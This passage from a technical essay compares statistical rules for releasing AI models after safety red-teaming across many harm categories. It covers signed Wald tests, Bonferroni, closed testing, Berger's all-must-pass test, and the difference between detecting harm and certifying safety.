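For 12 independent categories, the number of estimates above tolerance behaves like the number of heads in 12 coin tosses, and the cut-off for SW is 13.4. The model with 14 unsafe responses in every category has an SW of 19.4, with a p-value of about 0.6%, so the evaluator now refuses it.

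When two categories have correlation ρ, Pipper and colleagues give an explicit formula. Let a be the larger z and b the smaller, with a above zero. If b is at most ρa, then SW = a². Otherwise

SW = (a² + b² − 2ρab) / (1 − ρ²).

The smaller excess therefore counts only if it is larger than expected from the correlation alone. For example, if ρ = 0.5 and the larger excess is 2 standard errors, a smaller excess of 1 standard error adds nothing to the statistic. The null distribution is still a mixture of chi-squared distributions with zero, one and two degrees of freedom, weighted ½ − q, ½ and q. The weight q is ¼ when there is no correlation and falls towards zero as the correlation approaches 1.

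### How much power it gains

Pipper and colleagues compare their signed Wald test with the minimum p-value test, which rejects the all-safe null if the smallest p-value is low enough. They use Bahadur efficiency, the ratio of the sample sizes that two tests need for the same power as the significance level shrinks towards zero. For two categories, the signed Wald test is never less efficient. The tests are equally efficient if the smaller true excess, in standard errors, is at most ρ times the larger, where ρ is the correlation between the two estimates. The signed Wald test's advantage is greatest when the two excesses are equal. The minimum p-value test would then need 2/(1 + ρ) times as many prompts, or twice as many if the estimates are uncorrelated.

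At ordinary significance levels the gain is much smaller. For two independent categories with equal excesses, a 5% level and 80% power, the normal approximation implies that the minimum p-value test needs only about 20% more prompts than the signed Wald test. The signed Wald test can also be less powerful. If privacy is well within tolerance, the signed Wald test rejects only when hate is at least 2.06 standard errors above tolerance, while the minimum p-value test rejects at 1.96.

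Simulations by Pipper and colleagues are consistent with this. With two hypotheses, the gains were substantial when both nulls were false and the correlation was moderate or negative. They also simulated three outcomes modelled on a trial of the drug semaglutide in kidney disease, testing at the 2.5% level. With 500 patients, the power to detect an improvement in kidney function was 41% using signed Wald tests and 37% using minimum p-values. Giving that outcome and a combined score more weight raised the 41% to 45%, but cut the power to detect fewer deaths and major kidney events from 18% to 13%. An evaluator could use such weights to make the test more sensitive to weapons than to defamation, with a similar loss of power for defamation.

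*A framework for joint assessment of a terminal event and a score* (Holst, Nordland and colleagues, 2025) compares the same test with Holm's procedure for two hypotheses. At a 2.5% level, if the correlation is above 0.57, the signed Wald procedure always rejects at least one hypothesis when Holm does. At the 5% level used here, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.48. Below the threshold, either method can detect something the other misses.

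In simulations by Pipper and colleagues, false rejection rates stayed between 2.2% and 2.9%, close to the 2.5% target. But the rarest event they simulated had a probability of about 10%, ten times the tolerance in the running example, so the simulations provide little evidence about tests that count only a few unsafe responses.

### More than two categories

The efficiency result covers only two hypotheses. For more, Pipper and colleagues have no general formula for the statistic or its null distribution. They find the nearest safe point with an iterative algorithm and obtain the p-value by simulating the null many times. They leave a fuller theory of the null distribution to future work, and the advantage over the minimum p-value test may not carry over to 12 categories. The computation is easy when the categories are independent, because the weights are then the coin-toss probabilities.

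Al Mohamad and colleagues avoid the mixture. They count the categories whose estimates are above tolerance and compare the same statistic with the ordinary chi-squared cut-off with that many degrees of freedom. The cut-off is 3.84 if one category is above tolerance and 21.03 if all 12 are. They prove that the test keeps its level for any number of normally distributed estimates with known covariance. In their comparison, it is more powerful than the mixture test when no more than about half of the limits are broken.

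The table applies the tests to three models in the running example, with independent categories.

| Unsafe responses | Ordinary Wald, cut-off 21.0 | Signed Wald, cut-off 13.4 | Adaptive cut-off | Bonferroni, flag at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 in every category | 19.4, release | 19.4, refuse | 19.4 against 21.0, release | Release |
| 4 in every category | 43.6, refuse | 0, release | 0, release | Release |
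| 20 in one category, 9 in each other | 11.2, release | 10.1, release | 10.1 against 3.8, refuse | Refuse |

Only the signed Wald test detects the model with a slight excess in every category, but it misses the model with one bad category. Its cut-off allows for all 12 categories being at the tolerance, even when the data suggest that most are not.

Cox and Shi (2019) refine the adaptive test in *Simple Adaptive Size-Exact Testing for Full-Vector and Subvector Inference*. The simple version is somewhat conservative. Its false rejection rate can be as low as half the stated level, because it never rejects when every estimate is within tolerance. They correct this by lowering the cut-off when just one limit is active, and they lower it more the further the other categories are from their limits. The refined test has a size of exactly 5% when the estimates are normal with known variance. If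 all categories but one are far inside tolerance, it becomes the ordinary one-sided test of the remaining category, with a cut-off of 1.64 standard errors. Unlike with Bonferroni, adding dozens of harmless categories would then barely affect the chance of detecting help with weapons.

*Testing Inequalities Linear in Nuisance Parameters* (2025) extends the method to limits that involve other unknown quantities. It calls the test "naïve" in one sense, because the test selects the limits that are active in the data and then treats them as equalities.

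### Finding the category at fault

A joint test that rejects the all-safe null doesn't identify which categories are unsafe. Closed testing often can, using a signed Wald test instead of a Bonferroni test for each group of categories. Suppose the model gives 17 unsafe responses on hate and 14 on privacy, and the two categories are independent. SW is 6.57, above the critical value of 4.23, so the evaluator rejects the null for the pair and can test each category at the full 5%. The p-value is 2.64% for hate and 13.4% for privacy, so the evaluator flags only hate. Holm's procedure would flag neither, because it requires the smaller p-value to be at most 2.5%.

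Testing every group of categories takes a lot of computation, since 12 categories form 4,095 groups. *Too Many, Too Improbable* (Mogensen and Markussen, 2021) proves that for a large family of tests that combine p-values, the computation need only grow with the square of the number of hypotheses.

Sometimes closed testing flags no category even though the joint test rejects. This happens for the model with 14 unsafe responses in every category, because each category's p-value is 13.4% and so none is significant in its own test at 5%. It cannot happen with Bonferroni, which rejects the all-safe null only by flagging a category. Statisticians call this property consonance, and Pipper and colleagues consider it "clearly a nice to have property but definitely not a crucial prerequisite". They add that without it, a joint rejection loses its meaning as a test for any effect and serves only as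 a step in the larger procedure. That seems to understate its value for a release decision, because the joint test limits false alarms to 5% whether or not a later step identifies an unsafe category. Under a detection rule, a joint rejection is therefore enough reason to refuse the model.

The evaluator can also say how widespread the problem is. Fisher's combination test, which Mogensen and Markussen trace to 1925, adds up −2 times the logarithm of each p-value and compares the sum with a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per category. It requires independent categories, but it needs no covariance matrix and works with exact binomial p-values. A p-value of 13.4% contributes 4.01, so the 12 categories give a total of 48.2, well above the cut-off of 36.4. Any group of four gives 16.1, above its cut-off of 15.5, while a group of three gives 12.0, below its cut-off of 12.6.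 For every group of four, the evaluator therefore rejects the hypothesis that all four categories are safe, and can conclude with 95% confidence that at least nine of the 12 are at or above the tolerance. The developer still has no single category to repair, but has good reason to look for a general weakness in how the model refuses harmful requests.

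## The case for no correction: every category must pass its own test

Under the some-unsafe null, the evaluator needs evidence that all 12 categories are safe before releasing the model. The simplest rule is to test each category at the 5% level, without correcting for the number of categories, and release the model only if every category passes.

### A fabric with nine standards

Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proposed this rule for quality control. His example is upholstery fabric, for which the American Society for Testing and Materials set nine standards, including a breaking strength of at least 50 pounds, resistance to 15,000 cycles of abrasion, colours that survive water and light, and a flammability test. A fabric that tears easily is unacceptable however well it resists fire. The buyer therefore starts from the null hypothesis that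 the fabric misses at least one standard, and accepts the fabric only if nine separate tests, each at level α, show that it meets every standard.

Berger calls the chance of accepting a bad fabric the consumer's risk, and the chance of refusing a good one the producer's risk. In red-teaming, these are the chances of a false pass and a false alarm. He thought the rule was very simple but could not find it in the literature on hypothesis testing or quality control. Statisticians now call it the intersection-union test because the null hypothesis is a union, and the buyer rejects it only when all the individual tests reject, which is an intersection of events.

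The all-must-pass test also has a practical advantage over a joint Wald test, which the nine fabric standards illustrate. Some of them concern an average, such as strength, while others concern how many samples pass. Berger notes that a realistic joint model of all nine would be very difficult to write down, though a test for each one is easy. A developer has the same difficulty if it tests the hate category with 1,000 graded prompts and the weapons category with a trial in which experts try to get help from the model. The all-must-pass test can combine the two results without a covariance matrix.

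In the running example, a category passes with at most 4 unsafe responses in 1,000, and the model passes if all 12 categories do. Equivalently, the model passes if the largest of the 12 p-values is at most 5%. A model with 2 unsafe responses in each of 11 categories and 5 in the last fails, because 5 unsafe responses give a p-value of 6.6%.

### Why the level needs no division

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the model is unsafe. Then at least one category has a true failure rate at or above its tolerance. Pick one such category and call it j. The model passes only if every category passes, and that includes j, so

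P(model passes) ≤ P(category j passes) ≤ α.

The first inequality holds because all 12 categories can pass only if category j passes. The second holds because the test for category j has level α. The bound therefore holds for any number of categories, however their results are related.

Each added category only adds another test that an unsafe model must pass. Applying the Bonferroni correction anyway would cut the highest possible false-pass rate from 2.9% to about 0.3%, even though the evaluator was willing to accept 5%, and would cause many more safe models to fail.

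Dependence between categories changes the false-pass rate but cannot raise it above 2.9%. If two categories are exactly at 1%, the other ten never fail, and the samples are independent, the model passes 0.08% of the time (2.9% of 2.9%). If the two categories shared prompts so completely that they always passed or failed together, the model would pass 2.9% of the time.

### The worst case

A test with level α is wasteful if its real error rate is always far below α. Berger's second theorem rules this out under mild conditions. The size of the whole test is exactly α if each category's chance of passing depends only on that category's true rate, equals α when that rate is exactly at the standard, and approaches 1 as the category gets safer.

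To see why, put category 1 exactly at its tolerance and make the others safer and safer. The chance that all K categories pass is at least

α − [P(category 2 fails) + … + P(category K fails)].

The sum in brackets shrinks towards zero, which leaves α. The rule is therefore most likely to wrongly pass an unsafe model when one category is at the limit and all the others are very safe. Berger considers this natural, since a product that misses many standards is easy to recognise as bad.

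In the running example the size is 2.9%, because failure counts are whole numbers and no cutoff gives each category's test a size of exactly 5%. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% in one category and zero in the other 11 passes 2.9% of the time. If the rate in those 11 is 0.2%, they sometimes fail their tests by chance, and the model passes only 1.6% of the time.

The theorem does not cover standards that set both a lower and an upper limit. For example, if a fabric is allowed to shrink by at most 5% and stretch by at most 2%, its chance of passing may never approach 1, even if it falls in the middle of that range. Failure rates in red-teaming have only an upper limit, so this exception does not apply.

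### Why no sensible rule does better

Berger also uses a theorem from Lehmann's *Testing Multiparameter Hypotheses* (1952) to prove that the rule is optimal among monotone tests without randomisation. A test is monotone if, whenever it passes one set of results, it also passes any set that is at least as good in every category. Among all such tests with level α, the all-must-pass test gives every safe model the highest chance of passing. In Berger's terms, it keeps the consumer's risk at α and makes the producer's risk as small as possible.

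The theorem requires that the test statistics have a joint density, that each depend only on its own category's true rate, and that making the categories safer make good results more likely. Counts of unsafe responses have no density, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the running example, but a short argument gives the same result there.

Suppose a monotone rule sometimes passes a model with 5 or more unsafe responses on hate. It must then also pass any model with 5 or fewer on hate and none elsewhere, because those results are at least as good. A model with a true rate of 1% on hate that never fails in the other categories gives such a result 6.6% of the time, so the rule would pass this unsafe model at least that often, which exceeds the 5% level. Any monotone rule that keeps the level must therefore refuse every model with 5 or more unsafe responses in any category. The all-must-pass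 test refuses only those models, so no such rule can pass more safe ones.

### Drug trials

Drug regulators have long used the same rule. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance to drug companies, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), distinguishes trials that succeed if any one of several outcomes improves from trials that succeed only if all of them do. In the first kind of trial, a burn treatment might count as effective if it either speeds healing or reduces scarring, so the company has to correct for having two chances to succeed by luck.

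A migraine drug trial may have to show both that more patients are free of pain two hours after taking the drug and that more are free of their most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea or sensitivity to light, at that time. The FDA calls outcomes like these co-primary endpoints and says they raise no multiplicity problem, because "there is only one path that leads to a successful outcome". Trials of combination vaccines usually also require a successful result for each pathogen.

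The FDA also addresses the complaint that a good drug can fail by bad luck on one outcome. If a trial has an 80% chance of success on each of two independent outcomes, it has only a 64% chance of success on both. Some have suggested compensating by testing each outcome at 6% or 7% instead of 5%. The FDA rejects this because every outcome is critical and a looser test would weaken the evidence on each. Berger's second theorem gives another reason. If a drug had no effect on one outcome and a very large effect on the other, testing at 7% would approve it almost 7% of the time. The FDA recommends a larger trial instead, and advises companies to think carefully before using more than two co-primary endpoints, far fewer than a developer with 12 harm categories would have.

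### Model upgrades

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, apply the rule to AI models. An upgrade can raise a model's average score while making it worse in one part of the evaluation, such as one language or one group of customers. They call each part a slice and set a tolerance for how far the new model's score may fall there. The null hypothesis for a slice is that the score has fallen by at least the tolerance. The developer runs both models on the same examples, calculates a p-value for each slice, and releases the new model only if the largest p-value is at most α, and otherwise keeps the old one in service.

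Their Theorem 1 states that, under this procedure, the probability of releasing a model with an excessive fall in any slice is at most α, with "no division of α by K". The proof is the one given above, plus a step for the old model, which cannot have fallen below itself. Zhang and colleagues present the theorem as a standard application and cite the FDA's guidance as a precedent. In one of their simulations with 32 slices, the rule released a slightly harmful upgrade in 2.6% of trials, against a 5% limit.

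The theorem requires the developer to fix the slices and tolerances in advance and to choose the new model without looking at the data that will certify it. The examples within a slice must be independent, but results may be related across slices. The guarantee covers only the joint decision, so a developer who wants to publish 32 confidence intervals that are all correct together still needs a correction.

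Another limit is that the 5% is the chance that the procedure releases a given unsafe model, not the share of released models that are unsafe. Suppose a developer tests 100 models in the running example. Ninety have a failure rate of exactly 1% in one category and no failures elsewhere, and ten are safe, each with a 50% chance of passing. On average, between two and three unsafe models and five safe ones pass, so about a third of the released models are unsafe. The share is this high, even though each unsafe model had less than a 5% chance of passing, because most of the models tested were unsafe.

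### The objection: models near the limit in several categories

The rule's error rate reaches its maximum only when one category is at the limit and the rest are very safe, and otherwise it can be tiny. Berger (1988), in *Uniformly More Powerful Tests for Hypotheses Concerning Linear Inequalities and Normal Means*, points out that if all K independent categories are exactly at their tolerances, the model passes with probability α^K. At the 5% level, that is 0.25% for two categories and a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for 12.

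*Learning the Optimal Composite Mediator* (2026) raises the same complaint about tests for mediation, in which a cause works through an intermediate variable. A researcher has to show that the cause affects the variable and that the variable affects the outcome. In simulations where neither effect existed, the all-must-pass test wrongly found mediation in 0% to 0.3% of runs, compared with about 5% for the paper's own test.

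It is fine for a release test to pass few unsafe models, but a model's chance of passing changes smoothly with its failure rates, so barely safe models rarely pass either. A model with a 0.9% failure rate in one category and no failures elsewhere passes about 5% of the time. With two such categories it passes about 0.3% of the time, although it is just as safe by the evaluator's definition. Statisticians call a test biased when some safe models pass less often than the stated error level. This bias can be reduced, though Berger notes that some is unavoidable, since Lehmann showed that in some problems of this kind no unbiased test exists without randomisation.

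### More powerful tests with strange rules

Berger's simplest improvement can be illustrated with two categories of 100,000 prompts each, enough for the normal approximation to be accurate. A category exactly at the 1% tolerance gives 1,000 unsafe responses on average, with a standard error of about 31. The ordinary rule requires 948 or fewer in both categories. Berger divides the range below 1,000 into ten bands, chosen so that a category exactly at the tolerance has a 5% chance of landing in each. The first band is 948 or fewer, the second is 949 to 959, and the last ends at 1,000. The model passes if both counts fall in the same band.

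This test passes every model that the ordinary rule passes, and some others, but has the same size. Suppose the first category is exactly at the tolerance. Whatever band the second count falls in, the first count has only a 5% chance of matching it, so the model passes at most 5% of the time. A higher failure rate in the first category makes a match even less likely. If both categories are at the tolerance, the chance of a match is 10 × 0.05² = 2.5%, ten times the 0.25% of the ordinary rule. With 12 categories at the tolerance, the chance is also ten times higher than under the ordinary rule, but it is still almost zero.

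The band test requires each category's estimate to be uncorrelated or negatively correlated with at least one other category's estimate. Liu and Berger (1993), in *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities*, remove this restriction. For two categories, they let an extra narrow region of results pass. When the estimates are uncorrelated or positively correlated, this region starts at the corner where both estimates only just pass and runs towards the point where both are exactly at the tolerance. When there are more categories, they group the categories in pairs, build an improved test for each pair, and require every pair to pass. Because every pair must pass, the combined test needs no correction for the number of pairs.

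The gains are largest for models that rarely pass. In one of Liu and Berger's examples, with a 10% significance level and a correlation of about 0.1, the chance of passing rises from 5.9% to 10.6% when both true rates are half a standard error inside the tolerance. When both are 2.5 standard errors inside, it rises from 82.7% to 82.9%. The gains also shrink as the correlation becomes more positive, and positive correlation is to be expected when categories share prompts.

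These tests give some results that are hard to defend. Under the band test, a model with 990 unsafe responses in each of two categories passes. A model with 990 in the first and 900 in the second fails, despite having fewer unsafe responses, because its two counts are in different bands. Berger describes a second, still more powerful test that adds bands above 1,000. It would pass a model with 1,040 unsafe responses in each category, even though both observed rates are over the limit. He calls this property "rather counterintuitive" and suggests that such tests may be mainly of theoretical interest.

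Better design cannot remove the first oddity, because the all-must-pass test is already the most powerful monotone test. Any test that is more powerful everywhere must be non-monotone, which means it will sometimes fail a model with better results than one it passes.

Perlman and Wu (1999), in *The Emperor's New Tests*, criticize the whole approach, arguing that an estimate almost on the boundary of the null hypothesis cannot be strong evidence against it, whatever the test's size and power. They also defend the low error rate that Berger treats as a defect. A product at the limit on two standards is easier to tell apart from a good one than a product at the limit on only one, so a reasonable test should pass it less often. The new tests work by passing more results, so they also raise every unsafe model's chance of passing, though never above 5%. Perlman and Wu concede that such a test might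 suit someone sure in advance that no product would be near the limit on every standard, but they doubt that many practitioners hold that view.

Perlman and Wu quote the other side, Berger and his co-author Hsu, as believing that "notions of size, power, and unbiasedness are more fundamental than 'intuition'". That is a poor principle for a safety rule, though it may be a fair one in a dispute between mathematicians. A developer refused with 990 unsafe responses in one category and 900 in a second could have passed with 90 more in the second, and no regulator could explain that to the public. The published tests also assume normally distributed estimates with a known covariance. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% tolerance, the counts are too coarse for ten bands, and the band test can pass an unsafe model more than 5% of the time.

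In a related dispute over drug equivalence, Perlman and Wu recommend collecting more observations instead of inventing new tests. That works here too. With 2,000 prompts in a category instead of 1,000, the category passes if it has at most 12 unsafe responses, and a category with a true unsafe-response rate of 0.5% passes about 79% of the time instead of 44%.

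## Failing to find harm versus showing safety

The all-must-pass test is a certification rule, which assumes the model is unsafe unless the data show otherwise. The Bonferroni correction and the joint Wald test are usually used as detection rules, which assume the model is safe. The difference matters most when there is too little data to decide, because the model is then released under a detection rule but not under a certification rule.

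### A regression that is "not statistically significant"

System cards often reason from whether a test detected a difference. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on disallowed requests that combine text and images. It found a general improvement and added that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". A later appendix makes the same remark about GPT-6 Sol on extremism and GPT-6 Luna on sexual content involving minors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an August update to the models in ChatGPT, defines "comparably" as with "no statistically significant difference".

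The remark about Astra may accurately report a test, but it is weak evidence that the model did not get worse. A difference can fail to reach statistical significance because it is small or because the test had too few prompts. In the August update, OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences on its tests for users under 18, although GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.808 on eating disorders and the previous model scored 0.635. If a 17-point gain was not statistically significant on that test, a 17-point loss probably would not have been either.

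Astra's baseline was nearly perfect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 0.999 on hate in the image tests, or about one unsafe response per 1,000. Suppose the test has 1,000 prompts and the new model gives six unsafe responses, none on the prompt that the old model failed. The models then differ on seven prompts, and the exact McNemar test gives a one-sided p-value of 6.25%. The increase from one unsafe response to six would therefore not be significant at the 5% level.

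To show that there was no regression, the evaluator has to reverse the null hypothesis, as *SafeStart* does for its repaired models. The evaluator first sets the largest acceptable increase in the failure rate, because no finite sample can prove that the increase is exactly zero. Suppose this margin is 0.5 percentage points. A simple exact test uses the fact that the failure rate cannot rise by more than the share of prompts on which only the new model fails. If this happens on one of 1,000 prompts, the 95% upper limit for that share is 0.47%, so the evaluator can rule out a rise of 0.5 points. With two such prompts the limit is 0.63%, which is too high. With six it is 1.2%, so the regression that was "not significant" could have added more than a percentage point to the failure rate.

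Both kinds of test should compare the models prompt by prompt. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use the exact McNemar test to detect whether a faster version of a model has lost accuracy. They point out that two models tested on the same examples have correlated scores. If each model is right about half the time, and one is right and the other wrong on 10% of examples, ignoring the correlation overstates the standard error of the difference by a factor of about 2.2. This mistake hides real regressions under a detection rule but only makes passing harder under a certification rule.

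Kübler and colleagues also find that their test can detect accuracy losses as small as 0.3 percentage points. A developer might accept a loss that small in return for a faster model. A test can detect a trivial change if it has enough examples, or miss a serious one if it has too few. The evaluator therefore needs to state the largest acceptable loss as well as a p-value.

### Fewer prompts make detection easier to pass

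In the running example, an uncorrected detection rule misses a model with a 2% failure rate on weapons and no failures elsewhere about 15% of the time. If the developer tests only 100 weapons prompts instead of 1,000, the cut-off for flagging the category becomes 4 unsafe responses, and the rule misses the same model 86% of the time. If the developer tested no prompts, the rule would always miss it.

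Under a certification rule, 100 prompts are never enough to clear a category, because a model whose unsafe-response rate is right at the 1% tolerance would still give 100 safe responses 37% of the time. The developer needs at least 299 prompts, all with safe responses.

A developer who wants to release a model therefore has an incentive to test less under a detection rule and more under a certification rule. This is a strong practical argument for certification when the developer runs its own tests.

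Zhang and colleagues give an example of a model upgrade whose true score is 0.20 lower than the old model's. The tolerance is a fall of 0.05, and the estimated fall has a standard error of 0.10. A developer who releases the upgrade unless the fall is significantly larger than the tolerance would release it 56% of the time, even though the true fall is four times the tolerance. If the developer instead requires the fall to be significantly smaller than the tolerance, the release rate drops to 0.08%.

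### A simulated release

In their main simulation, Zhang and colleagues compare several release rules on the same artificial data. On each example, the new model scores either 0.2 higher or 0.2 lower than the old one, and the tolerance is an average fall of 0.02. In the harmful scenario, the true average score falls by 0.022 in one slice, just beyond the tolerance, and rises by 0.08 in every other slice. They ran 20,000 trials for each setting, with 1, 8 or 32 slices. The table gives the share of trials in which each rule released the harmful model with 512 examples per slice.

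| Release rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every estimate is within tolerance | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No detected harm, with Bonferroni | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| All-must-pass, exact test | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| All-must-pass, exact test with Bonferroni | 2.9% | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| All-must-pass, Hoeffding bound | 0.36% | 0.33% | 0.32% |

The Hoeffding bound in the last row holds for any scores within a known range, which makes it very cautious. The rule in the first row uses no statistical test. Its error rate is about 41% because the harmful slice is so close to the limit that its estimate often falls on the safe side by chance.

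The second row rises because the correction makes harm harder to detect. On average, the new model scores higher on about 230 of the 512 examples in a slice exactly at the tolerance, and on about 228 in the harmful slice. With one slice, the rule detects harm if there are 211 or fewer such examples, but the Bonferroni correction for 32 slices lowers that cut-off to 196.

The contrast between 99.7% and 2.6% is extreme partly because the harmful model is only just over the tolerance. Any detection rule that rarely refuses a model at the tolerance will also rarely refuse one slightly beyond it. Quadrupling the examples to 2,048 per slice would reduce the 99.7% only to about 99.4%. A larger violation is a fairer test of detection. If the bad slice fell by 0.04, twice the tolerance, the same rule with 512 examples per slice would release the model about 27% of the time with one slice and 77% with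 32, while the all-must-pass test would almost never release it. The original scenario is also close to the worst case for the all-must-pass test, so that test's error rate can't go much higher than the one in the table.

Correlation between slices makes little difference to these results. When Zhang and colleagues made all slices share the same random variation, the harmful model was released in 99.8% of trials under the detection rule and in 2.8% under the all-must-pass test.

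Certification can require a lot of test data, as a small experiment in the same paper shows. The researchers trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits, treated each digit as a slice and allowed accuracy on each slice to fall by up to 3 percentage points. The rule rejected the new model in all ten runs, although the new models were slightly more accurate on average than the existing ones. With only 35 to 37 test images per digit, the Hoeffding bound required an observed improvement of about 38 points, which is impossible when the existing model is already more than 90% accurate. Even if two models had identical observed accuracy, ruling out a fall of 3 points would take about 6,658 images per digit.

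Much of that sample size is due to the choice of bound. *ProxyGuard* (2026), a procedure for approving data releases, also starts from the null hypothesis that a release is bad, but its default bound accounts for how much the scores vary. If the old and new models disagreed on only 2% of images and were equally accurate overall, that bound would need about 1,000 images per digit.

### Who bears each error

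A false pass mainly harms users and the people whom others use the model to target. A false alarm mainly affects the developer, who has to delay the release or retrain the model, and users who would have benefited from the release. The same statistical fault can cause either error, depending on the release rule.

| | Test is too conservative (size below level) | Test rejects too often (size above level) |
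|---|---|---|
| **Detection rule** | More false passes, as with Bonferroni across many categories. Users and third parties bear the cost. | More false alarms, as with an oversized Wald test. The developer bears the cost. |
| **Certification rule** | More false alarms, as when an evaluator adds Bonferroni to the all-must-pass test. The developer bears the cost. | More false passes, as with an oversized test in a single category. Users and third parties bear the cost. |

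The word "conservative" is therefore misleading here, because under a detection rule a conservative test is more likely to pass a dangerous model. With Bonferroni, the model with a 2% failure rate on weapons passes 47% of the time, compared with 15% without the correction. It passes the uncorrected all-must-pass test fewer than twice in 100,000 attempts.

Under a certification rule, the correction instead makes safe models less likely to pass. Zhang and colleagues also simulated an upgrade that improved every slice by 0.01. With eight slices and 512 examples in each, the upgrade passed the all-must-pass test in 69% of trials without Bonferroni and in only 16% with it. The correction did reduce the false-pass rate, but that rate was already below 5%.

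An evaluator who relies on detecting harm can reduce false passes by accepting more false alarms. For the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol answer past ChatGPT conversations to estimate how often it would break OpenAI's content rules in ordinary use. It compared the results with those for GPT-5.5 using Fisher's exact test, a test for differences between two proportions, at a 10% level and "without correcting for multiple comparisons". This is the more cautious choice for a detection rule, though it may produce too many false positives.

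The test found an increase in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses. OpenAI released the model anyway, because it judged that the absolute rate was low and the model met its safety bar. In August, OpenAI found that the updated GPT-5.6 Sol was significantly worse than its predecessor on gore, sexual content and simulated conversations about self-harm. It added a safeguard against graphic sexual content and noted that live experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm. In these cards, OpenAI explains or fixes significant regressions but usually doesn't discuss the others further. How much scrutiny a regression gets therefore depends on the power of the test, which the cards don't report.

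### Why rejecting a joint null cannot certify a model

Rejecting the ordinary Wald test's null, that every failure rate equals its tolerance of 1%, does not show that a model is safe, even when most of the estimates are well below 1%. Suppose the model gives 2 unsafe responses in each of 11 categories and 30 on weapons. W is 111.5, more than five times the cut-off of 21.0, so the evaluator is right to conclude that the rates are not all 1%, but the model's observed failure rate on weapons is three times the tolerance.

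A one-sided version has the same problem. If the evaluator adds up only the squared distances below the tolerance, the statistic is 71.1, against a cut-off of 13.4. The 11 good categories supply all of it, and weapons adds nothing.

*Safe hypotheses testing with application to order restricted inference* (2026) analyses this kind of mistake, which arises in tests whose null and alternative hypotheses do not cover every possibility. Here, the null is that all rates equal the tolerance, and the alternative is that none is above it and at least one is below, so a model with 11 good categories and one bad one fits neither. Rejecting the null in favour of an alternative that is also false is called a Type III error. The paper calls a test safe if the probability of this error falls to zero as the sample grows, and proves that the usual distance-based test is not safe. In the weapons example, more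 prompts would make the error more likely.

The paper's remedy is to add a second test, called a certificate, of whether either the null or the alternative is true. In the running example, that could be a signed Wald test of the all-safe null. With 30 unsafe responses on weapons, its statistic is 40.4, so the evaluator would reject the all-safe null and withhold approval. With 14 unsafe responses, the statistic is 1.6, and the two tests together would support releasing a model with an observed failure rate of 1.4% on weapons. The evaluator would again be treating a failure to find harm as evidence of safety. The remedy works as the sample size grows without limit, but a developer has to decide using a limited number of prompts.

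If the evaluator reversed the joint null to assume that all 12 categories are unsafe, rejecting it would show only that at least one category is safe, which is not enough to justify a release. As Pipper and colleagues explain, rejecting an intersection of hypotheses implies only that at least one of them is false.

### What a joint confidence region would need

There is a valid way to certify a model with the Wald statistic, but it is expensive. The evaluator forms a 95% confidence region, which contains every set of rates r for which

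(p̂ − r)ᵀ V̂⁻¹ (p̂ − r) ≤ c,

where c is the chi-squared cut-off for the number of categories. In large samples, this region contains the true rates about 95% of the time. If the whole region lies below the tolerance in every category, the evaluator can release the model with at most a 5% chance of a false pass.

The region is an ellipsoid centred on the estimates. In each category it extends √c standard errors above the estimate, whatever the correlations. With 12 categories, c is 21.03, so every estimate must be more than √21.03 = 4.59 standard errors below its tolerance. The table compares this margin with those the other methods require, using the normal approximation.

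| Categories | Joint Wald region | Bonferroni | All-must-pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 1.96 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 4.59 | 2.64 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 11.15 | 3.29 | 1.64 |

The margin for the Wald region grows roughly with the square root of the number of categories, much faster than the margin for Bonferroni. The number of prompts needed to certify the same observed rates grows with the square of the margin. With 12 categories, the Wald region therefore needs about eight times as many prompts per category as the all-must-pass test, and with 100 categories it needs about 46 times as many.

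With 1,000 prompts per category and a 1% tolerance, no model could pass, because even an estimate of zero is only 3.18 standard errors below the tolerance, with the standard error calculated at a true rate of 1%. To pass, the developer would need almost 2,100 prompts in each of the 12 categories and no unsafe responses. With 100 categories, it would need about 12,300 prompts in each.

A one-sided region reduces the margin for 12 independent categories from 4.59 to 3.66, the square root of the signed Wald cut-off of 13.4. That is still more than Bonferroni requires, and 1,000 prompts are too few to meet it.

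The Wald region is so demanding because it supports many more conclusions than the release decision requires. It simultaneously bounds every weighted average of the failure rates and every difference between them, including the difference between the hate and privacy failure rates. Bonferroni supports 12 separate claims of safety, but the release decision requires only one, that all the categories are safe. With 12 categories, the Wald region reduces the highest false-pass rate to about two in a million, although the evaluator was willing to accept 5%.

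The Wald distance can still be useful if the evaluator measures it from the right null. Under the some-unsafe null, the evaluator measures from the estimates to the nearest set of rates that counts as unsafe. A set is unsafe if at least one category's rate is at or above its tolerance, so the shortest distance is the smallest margin among the 12 categories, measured in standard errors. Releasing the model if this margin is at least 1.64 is the same as applying the all-must-pass test.

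## Do the tests keep their stated error rates as categories multiply?

A 5% level limits errors only if the evaluator calculates the cut-off correctly. For a Wald test, this gets harder with every added category. In one published simulation with 26 hypotheses, the test rejected a true null 90% of the time at a stated level of 5%. Bonferroni keeps to its stated level much better, but it can also exceed it if the evaluator uses a normal approximation to calculate p-values for rare failures. Both methods go wrong when the prompts in a category are not independent.

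### Why a Wald test rejects too often

The Wald statistic scales the observed distances by an estimated covariance matrix. For K categories, this matrix has K(K+1)/2 distinct entries, or 3 for two categories, 78 for 12 and 5,050 for 100. The evaluator has to estimate all of them from the same responses used to calculate the failure rates.

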